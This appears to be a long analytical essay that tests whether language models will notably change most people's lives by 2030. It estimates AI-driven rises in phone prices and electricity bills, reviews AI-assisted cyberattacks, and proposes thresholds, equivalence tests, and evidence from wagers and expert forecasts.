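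The 29 percent does not mean that the same phone costs 29 percent more. Manufacturers are dropping their cheapest models, which raises the average price of the rest even if no price tag changes. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) gives enough figures for a rough estimate of how much this matters. Phones under $200 made up 42 percent of shipments in 2025, and IDC expects them to make up 19 percent in 2027. Suppose they cost $130 on average (an invented figure). The other phones must then have averaged about $690 in 2025. If both prices stay fixed and only the shares change, the average in 2027 is

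0.19 × 130 + 0.81 × 690 ≈ $584

That is 28 percent above the 2025 average, and IDC expects the average to rise 50 percent over the two years. So more than half of the increase could come from cheap phones disappearing. This estimate is somewhat too high, because a phone whose price rises from $190 to $210 also leaves the cheap group.

People who would have bought a cheap phone lose most, because they now have to pay more, buy second-hand or keep their old one. IDC expects shipments in 2027 to fall 20.1 percent in the Middle East and Africa but only 3 percent in the United States, where people buy more expensive phones and often pay in instalments.

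Factors other than AI have also contributed to this. Memory makers invested too little after the post-Covid slump, according to ICTbusiness' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026*. IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑* (2026) reports that processors and other components have become more expensive too. In many poorer countries, inflation, weak currencies and expensive credit have left people with less to spend, as HeadTopics' *IDC、インフレと地政学リスクでAndroid端末やPCの出荷台数が大幅減少すると予測* describes. But weak demand explains the lost sales better than it explains the higher prices. AI is probably the main cause of the higher prices, though its share is hard to quantify.

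The average phone costs $131 more than in 2025, or about $33 a year for someone who keeps it for four years. Most of the world's adults own a smartphone and will replace it before 2030, so billions of people may pay more. IDC expects the average price to peak in the second quarter of 2028, when the shorter version of Newport's window ends.

### Electricity bills

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice the 485 they used in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that AI facilities account for about 75 percent of the increase:

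0.75 × (1,000 − 485) ≈ 386 terawatt-hours

An earlier IEA report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, put all data centres at around 3 percent of global electricity demand in 2030, so the growth due to AI would be a little over 1 percent of demand. That would be too little to change most people's bills if it were spread evenly, but it is concentrated in a few places. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, and the IEA expects some will never be built.

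A new data centre can push household bills up or down. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year, sells a billion kilowatt-hours and pays 5 cents to generate each one. It has to charge 15 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs. A data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours, and the utility has to run more expensive power stations, which raises the average generation cost to 6 cents. If the existing lines and plants can meet the extra demand, fixed costs fall to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and the price falls to 14. If the utility has to spend another $60 million a year on new lines and plants, the price rises to almost 19 cents.

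Until recently, American utilities seem to have been mostly in the first situation. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) studies prices from 2015 to 2024. Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centres' effect on bills look better than it is. To deal with this, the paper uses the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, chosen as something that would affect where data centres go but not what electricity costs. Fibre-optic cables tend to run along the highways, and data centres tend to be built near the cables.

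One estimate is that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's rates by about 6 percent, but I would not rely on that number.

The finding that data centres had not raised household electricity rates by 2024 is more secure than the finding that they had lowered them. The second finding comes from applying an estimate for the full ten years to the last five, and the estimate from the later years alone is half as large. Highways may also be related to electricity prices in ways that the controls for population and GDP miss. When Watten and colleagues left the highways out and compared each state with itself over time, the effect was close to zero.

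Conditions have since changed in some regions. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in future years. According to its independent monitor, including data centres in those auctions accounted for $11.11 of the $114.50 wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026 (Monitoring Analytics, *MARKET MONITOR FINDS PJM WHOLESALE ELECTRICITY MARKETS COMPETITIVE*, 2026). A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $11 more a month if its supplier passed on the whole amount. The wholesale cost had risen by $38.34 per megawatt-hour in a year, so the effect of data centres on the auctions explains at most 29 percent of the rise. The monitor did not count any effect of data centres on fuel or transmission costs.

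Much of the extra cost comes from data centres that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts. *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* (Phillips) reports that PJM's market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from four auctions to data centres. PJM's board accepts that data centres are a root cause of the shortage, but argues that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable.

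*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 announced data-centre projects by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Building new gas plants near the data centres would reduce the increase to 0.92 cents. Since many of the projects will probably never open, even the lower figure may be too high.

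Nationally, electricity prices have so far risen little beyond inflation, so there is little increase to attribute to AI. Utility Dive (2026) reports that average electricity rates rose 2.6 percent faster than inflation between 2024 and 2025, and were 3 percent above their 2019 level after inflation. But households see the increase before adjusting for inflation, which is 33 percent since 2019, and many people blame data centres.

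On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. At least 33 went against the industry, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), although only some of these were outright bans. The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where 325 people voted against stricter reviews of large projects and 105 voted for them. The measure would not have affected the data centre already under construction there (Greenwood, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, 2026).

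These votes are weak evidence of how much AI has changed people's lives, because many voters were trying to prevent something they expected. The Straits Times' *US midterms* cites a September poll in which 72 percent of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community. Most of them presumably don't live near one. A local ban may keep out noise and traffic, but it won't protect a town from higher bills if the developer builds elsewhere on the same grid. Phillips's *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* reports a complaint from the state's official advocate for electricity customers that hardly any of the data centres Maryland residents are paying for are in Maryland.

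### Attacks on computers

Language models can help criminals find a weakness in a program, write the code to exploit it and try it on thousands of targets. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The Centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but otherwise not new, and it thought ordinary good practice would stop nearly all of them.

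Some of the clearest numbers come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate them out. A single flaw in a widely used product can also lead hundreds of organisations to report breaches in the same fortnight. One report may concern ten customers or ten million, so the count doesn't measure how many people the attacks affected.

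Security researchers trying to make software safer used OpenAI and Google models to look for mistakes in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, and found two critical ones. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, but word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass attacks on real sites.

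Nearly everyone who uses the internet was exposed to those flaws, but most people probably noticed nothing worse than a website that didn't load. The flaws existed before any model found them, and PHP is safer without them. Eventually, AI could help defenders more than attackers, especially if it makes it easy to prove that software is free of certain bugs. Attacks do seem to have increased, probably in good part because of AI, but there is no sign so far that they have seriously harmed a majority of people anywhere.

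### Building AI and using it

When companies buy memory chips for AI, they make phones more expensive, whether or not anyone ends up wanting the AI. It is therefore debatable whether higher phone prices are an effect of language models or only of investors' enthusiasm for them.

One way to decide is to ask what would happen if the spending stopped.

| Effect | If companies stopped building AI data centres | Mainly due to |
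|---|---|---|
| Phone and PC prices | would ease, after a delay | investment |
| Electricity bills | could fall, or rise if new plants stood idle | investment and use |
| AI-assisted attacks | would continue with existing models | use |

If utilities build power stations for data centres that never open, the remaining customers have to cover the cost. A collapse of the AI boom could therefore leave households with higher electricity bills than its success would, as Watten and colleagues warn. Some states now require large new customers to sign long contracts or pay a minimum bill.

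Building AI and using it are also hard to separate, because data centres both serve current customers and train future models. The IEA reports that capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to grow by 75 percent in 2026, to at least $700 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because data centres last for years and also earn money from other companies' AI and from ordinary cloud computing, but it suggests that much of the construction is for customers the companies expect but do not yet have.

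Newport's words could support either answer. His hypothesis is about a large language model "revolution", which could include the money spent on it. The Impacts rule also favours counting phone prices, because a buyer pays them whatever the reason. But Newport's reasons for the null hypothesis were about what the models could do and whether they were worth their cost. If the models proved useless and phones became more expensive anyway, it would be odd to say he had been wrong about the technology.

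If the effects of AI investment count, higher phone prices are the effect most likely to reach a majority of people before the window closes, but they must also be notable. An American household on PJM's grid that buys two phones every four years pays about $66 more a year for phones and $133 more for electricity. The total is roughly $200, or a quarter of 1 percent of the median household income, and few such households would call that a notable change. The change is notable for someone in a poor country who can no longer afford a phone. IDC expects manufacturers to ship 353 million fewer phones under $200 in 2027 than in 2025, but even if each one represented a different person, those people would make up only about 4 percent of the world's population.

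Counting only the effects of using AI excludes most of the rise in phone prices and the cost of preparing for data centres that may never open. It still includes the attacks and the electricity that people's use of AI requires. Neither has yet made a notable difference to most people, so the null hypothesis survives whether or not the effects of investment are counted, though more easily if they are not. It is much easier to imagine an attack changing that than higher phone prices. If criminals used AI to shut down a country's banks or hospitals for several weeks, most people there would notice, and the harm would clearly come from the use of AI rather than from investment in it.

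## A test with thresholds and dates

Newport gave his hypothesis an end date but no threshold, so in 2030 two people could look at the same data and announce opposite results. "Notable impact" has at least three reasonable readings:

- **Weak:** most people notice some change in their daily lives.
- **Middle:** a majority have a measurable change in their work, income, schooling or prices.
- **Strong:** language models change life about as much as an earlier general-purpose technology, meaning one that nearly every industry can use, such as electricity or the internet.

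The null hypothesis denies the change in each case, so it is easiest to refute on the weak reading and hardest on the strong one. The middle reading is probably closest to what Newport meant. He spoke of a material impact on people's day-to-day experience, which sounds like more than noticing something new, but he didn't require an impact as large as the internet's.

### Proposed thresholds

All the thresholds in the first table are proposals, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones before the data arrive.

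| | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | share of people who can describe a change AI has made to their own lives, felt at least weekly | hourly pay; time moved to different tasks; test scores; cost of living | AI's contribution to growth in total factor productivity, 2027 to 2029 |
| Smallest effect that matters (proposed) | half of the population | 2 percent of pay; 10 percent of working time; 0.1 standard deviations in test scores; 2 percent of household spending | 0.6 percentage points a year |
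| Population | US adults | US residents of school age or older | US businesses |
| Comparison that isolates AI | the same question about a technology few people use | similar workers, schools and regions that got AI tools at different times | similar industries and firms that adopted AI early or late |
| Closing date | May 2028 | December 2029 | December 2029, using figures published by the end of 2030 |

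The second table gives the possible verdicts. The intervals are 90 percent confidence intervals unless the text below says otherwise.

| Reading | Would refute the null | Would confirm the null | Would leave it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | interval for the share lies wholly above 50 percent | interval lies wholly below 50 percent | interval includes 50 percent |
| Middle | groups with a change beyond any threshold make up over half the population | groups with all their changes inside the thresholds make up over half | neither kind of group reaches half |
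| Strong | interval lies wholly outside ±0.6 points | interval lies wholly inside ±0.6 points | interval crosses either limit |

A survey alone can test the weak reading, but people tend to say yes when asked whether a technology has changed their lives. The survey should therefore ask a random half of the sample about AI and the other half about a technology few people use, such as virtual-reality headsets. If 58 percent say AI has changed their lives and 12 percent say headsets have, a fair estimate for AI is the difference, 46 percent. Anyone who wants to judge Newport's claim at seven years can repeat the survey in May 2030.

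The middle reading is harder to test because nobody can observe the same person's life with and without AI. Researchers can estimate only the average effect for a group, so they should divide the population in advance by occupation, age and region, estimate the effect on each group, and add up the people in the groups that cross a threshold. Pay can't be the only indicator. At the rates of pass-through in the Danish study, a tool that saved its users a full day each week would raise their pay by less than 2 percent. The 10 percent threshold for working time is half a day a week, and 0.1 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. (Schoolchildren are too few to make a majority by themselves.)

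A group measured on several indicators has several chances to cross a threshold by luck. With four indicators, researchers could use 97.5 percent intervals to refute the null, which keeps the risk of a false alarm for each group at about 5 percent. They don't need this correction to confirm the null, because a group has to pass on every indicator.

The 0.6-point threshold for the strong reading comes from Karger and colleagues, who cite an estimate that the information technology boom of the late 1990s raised total factor productivity growth by that much. The boom included computers of every kind, so the threshold may be too high for a change like the internet alone. The boom looks larger in labour productivity, which grew by 2.2 percent a year in the 1990s, 2.7 percent from 2000 to 2007, and only 1.4 percent from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2021).

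National figures can't confirm the null on the strong reading by 2030. Suppose again that growth in a typical year strays from its trend by one point. The interval around a three-year average is then

±1.645 ÷ √3 ≈ ±0.95 points

which is too wide to fit inside ±0.6 whatever the estimate turns out to be. National figures could still refute the null, but only if AI appeared to be adding more than about 1.5 points a year. Comparisons between industries are more precise, though they miss anything AI does to all industries alike.

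### A worked example

Confirming the null requires an equivalence test, which can be done with two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level or, equivalently, by checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the negligible range.

Suppose a study estimates that AI has raised a group's pay by 0.3 percent, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to 1.5 percent. The standard error is half the width of the interval divided by 1.645:

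1.2 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.73 percentage points

An ordinary test against zero gives P = 0.68. The equivalence test gives a different result for each threshold.

| Threshold | Test against a loss that size | Test against a gain that size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | P = 0.04 | P = 0.17 | inconclusive |
| 2 percent | P = 0.001 | P = 0.01 | precise null |

With a threshold of 1 percent, the study rules out a meaningful loss but not a meaningful gain, because the interval runs up to 1.5. If the estimate stayed at 0.3, the researchers would have to narrow the interval to ±0.7 to rule out the gain too, which would take almost three times as many people. With a threshold of 2 percent, the study already rules out both.

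If −0.9 to 1.5 were a 95 percent interval instead, the 90 percent interval would be about −0.7 to 1.3, and neither result would change.

### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon wager

Two economists agreed on a test of productivity before ChatGPT existed. Erik Brynjolfsson, who later co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, bet Robert Gordon that US private nonfarm business productivity would grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. They registered the bet on Long Bets, a website for public predictions.

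Recent history favoured Gordon. Productivity had grown by only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s, so growth would have to increase by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to be right. According to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021), Gordon thought the slow growth of recent decades might mean that long-term growth was ending, though he conceded that the pandemic would help a little by pushing firms to digitise. Brynjolfsson expected AI to affect almost every industry and to raise productivity after an initial dip, a pattern known as a J-curve.

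Brynjolfsson is ahead. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives growth of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. With 6.75 of the ten years gone, the growth he needs from now on is

(1.018^10 ÷ 1.022^6.75)^(1 ÷ 3.25) − 1 ≈ 1.0 percent a year

That is well below the 1.5 percent of the sluggish cycle before the pandemic. If growth averages 1.5 percent from here, with the same one-point variation from year to year, he wins about five times in six. Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* put his chance at 66 percent in August, which looks low, but only 14 people had made forecasts. (The wager's "private" sector leaves out government enterprises, which the usual quarterly figure includes. The two series grow at nearly the same rate, so this should matter only in a close finish.)

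A win for Brynjolfsson would be poor evidence against the AI null hypothesis, because the wager compares productivity growth in the 2020s with a fixed number, not with what growth would have been without AI. He has built up his lead since ChatGPT came out, but partly because productivity was recovering from its fall in 2022. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a co-founder of Brynjolfsson's company, reports that another co-founder, Daniel Rock, thinks the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too young to appear there.

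A win for Gordon would be more informative. Productivity growth would have to fall below 1 percent a year just as firms were deploying agents. That would count against the strong reading, although a bad recession could also push growth that low.

### Bets on an upheaval

Other wagers set much higher thresholds. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that US GDP per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a year at some point before the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person took the opposite side. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is

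60 ÷ (60 + 240) = 20 percent

Someone who gives explosive growth a 25 percent chance should also accept these odds, so MacAskill's side doesn't necessarily consider it likely.

The terms compare GDP per person with its highest level up to a year earlier, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and then rebounded to 98, it would have grown by more than 15 percent but still be below its old peak. The population includes only human beings, even if official statistics someday count AI systems.

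In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, a writer who is sceptical of AI, offered Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy would stay "normal" until 14 February 2029. To win, deBoer would have to be right about 17 conditions. *zeshen's Shortform* lists them, and they include limits on unemployment, GDP and productivity. Unemployment must not exceed 18 percent, inflation-adjusted GDP must stay between 30 percent below and 35 percent above its 2026 level, and productivity must not grow by more than 8 percent in any year or 20 percent over three years.

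These ranges are enormous, but deBoer loses the bet if even one condition fails. If each condition had a 97 percent chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that all 17 held would be 0.97^17, or about 60 percent. Traders in the Manifold prediction market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him a 61 percent chance. The riskiest condition may be that no official occupational category loses half its jobs. In a separate market, Manifold traders gave that condition a 71 percent chance of holding. zeshen would take deBoer's side on every condition except this one, because some of the categories are so small that one of them could easily shrink by half. Such a loss need not have anything to do with AI.

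If MacAskill's side won, or if deBoer lost because unemployment had reached 18 percent, AI would be an obvious possible cause, and the result would be strong evidence against the null on every reading. The opposite results would be only weak evidence for the null, because growth of 10 percent in a year would still lose MacAskill's bet and unemployment of 15 percent would still count as "normal" under deBoer's. Suppose the chance that all of deBoer's conditions hold is 98 percent if the null is true and 75 percent if it is false (both figures are invented). A win for deBoer would then raise the probability of the null from 30 percent to only 36 percent.

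Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also forecast growth far below MacAskill's threshold, at about 3.5 percent a year, even if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Most of the disagreement among experts about the long run was over what such systems would do to the economy rather than how soon they would exist, so new benchmark records will do little to settle it.

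Some wagers can't help answer Newport's question because of their dates or terms. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks AI, like electricity, will take decades to have its full effect. His *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes their bet on dramatic economic change. The bet runs until the end of 2044, well over a decade after Newport's window closes.

A bet on an AI market crash by the end of 2026 has the opposite problem, because its thresholds are now far too low to be informative. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), required two of three things for a crash: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter with less than $8.5 billion in data-centre revenue at the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic $17 billion,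 so the crash side can no longer realistically win. But the result is weak evidence about whether most people's lives have changed.

### What an expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from its 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The panel also includes "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

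One question is how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, of the century, such as electricity; and level 9, of the millennium, such as the printing press. In 2025 the experts gave a 16 percent chance that AI would matter no more than a "technology of the year" like the VCR.

On the weak reading, a technology as important as the VCR would refute the AI null hypothesis, because the VCR changed how most American families spent their evenings. The 16 percent is therefore not the experts' probability for the null on that reading.

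The scale fits the strong reading better. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the experts gave level 8 a 35 percent chance, level 9 a 24 percent chance and level 10, on a par with the rise of humans, an 11 percent chance. That leaves a 30 percent chance that AI falls short of electricity by 2040. The chance that it falls short by 2030 must be higher, because AI would have ten fewer years to spread.

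The panel's forecasts of capabilities were too cautious in at least one famous case. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30 percent. About a year later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. This is only weak evidence that the panel also underestimates AI's effects, because a proof, unlike many of those effects, doesn't require firms to reorganise.

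Some of the panel's questions have no outside answer, so the Institute asks what the panellists themselves will say in a later year. A reader can mistake these forecasts of opinion for forecasts of events. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and that 25 percent is not a probability of rapid progress. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute revised its account of one such question after critics objected to how it had presented the answers. A panel's vote would also be a poor way to settle the null hypothesis, because it would measure opinion, and the experts could all change their minds about what "notable" means.

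### How to get the answer one wants

The simplest way to bend a test is to choose the threshold after seeing the result. In the worked example, someone could pick 2 percent to get a precise null or 1 percent to keep the question open. DeBoer chose economic indicators for his bet because vaguer terms let people "move the goalposts endlessly", as Kling quotes him in *AI and the Economy*. But numerical terms can shift too, unless the parties also agree on the data series and how to treat revisions. MacAskill and Moll agreed to wait for the government's third estimate if the result falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, to ignore later revisions, and to let a neutral arbiter decide if the series disappears. The parties to *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD*, a wager on the US unemployment rate, discussed what to do if the government stopped collecting the data for political reasons.

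The thresholds have to apply to changes in both directions, and to groups rather than the population as a whole. Suppose AI raises the pay of 30 percent of workers by 4 percent, lowers the pay of another 30 percent by 4 percent and leaves the rest unchanged. Counting only the losses or only the gains would make AI look like a disaster or a boom, while the average effect is zero. But pay has changed by more than 2 percent for 60 percent of workers, so the null is false on the middle reading.

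An average can also mislead when a small group has a very large gain or loss. If AI raised the pay of one worker in ten by 30 percent and did nothing for the others, average pay would rise by 3 percent, past the 2 percent threshold. If it cut the pay of one worker in twenty by 20 percent, average pay would fall by only 1 percent, and the effect would count as negligible under the test. Newport's claim is about most people, so neither case refutes it. But a 20 percent loss is serious for the people who suffer it, and researchers should report it separately.

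People who want to declare the null refuted are most likely to treat use as impact. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. That sounds notable, but the effect also depends on how much time AI saves in those hours:

time saved = share of hours assisted × saving in those hours

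A 10 percent saving would total 1.8 percent of working time, or about 43 minutes in a 40-hour week. The same reasoning applies to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. But many effects depend on use, so if assisted hours stalled at 5 percent, most of the larger forecasts for work would be hard to believe.

Researchers will have more trouble finding a comparison group as the closing dates approach. Just over half of American workers didn't use AI regularly in the summer of 2026, so researchers can still compare users with non-users. If 95 percent of workers used it, the remaining 5 percent would be unusual people in unusual jobs. With the same total sample, the interval around the estimate would also be about 2.3 times as wide as with equal numbers of users and non-users.

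Giving offices the tools in random order, as suggested for studying entry-level hiring, would avoid this problem. Even after every office had the tools, researchers could compare those that got them early with those that got them late, provided the study covered the months when only some had them. Employers and statistical agencies have to start before the rollout is over, because nobody can randomise it afterwards.

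When no region or industry is left untouched by AI, a forecast can replace the comparison group, but only if it excludes AI's effects. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that the Congressional Budget Office first added an allowance for AI to its productivity forecast in February 2026. If AI raised productivity by exactly that allowance, comparing actual growth with the forecast in 2030 would show no effect. A forecast from before ChatGPT's release is a safer baseline, though it was also made without knowledge of later tariffs, immigration rules and interest rates.
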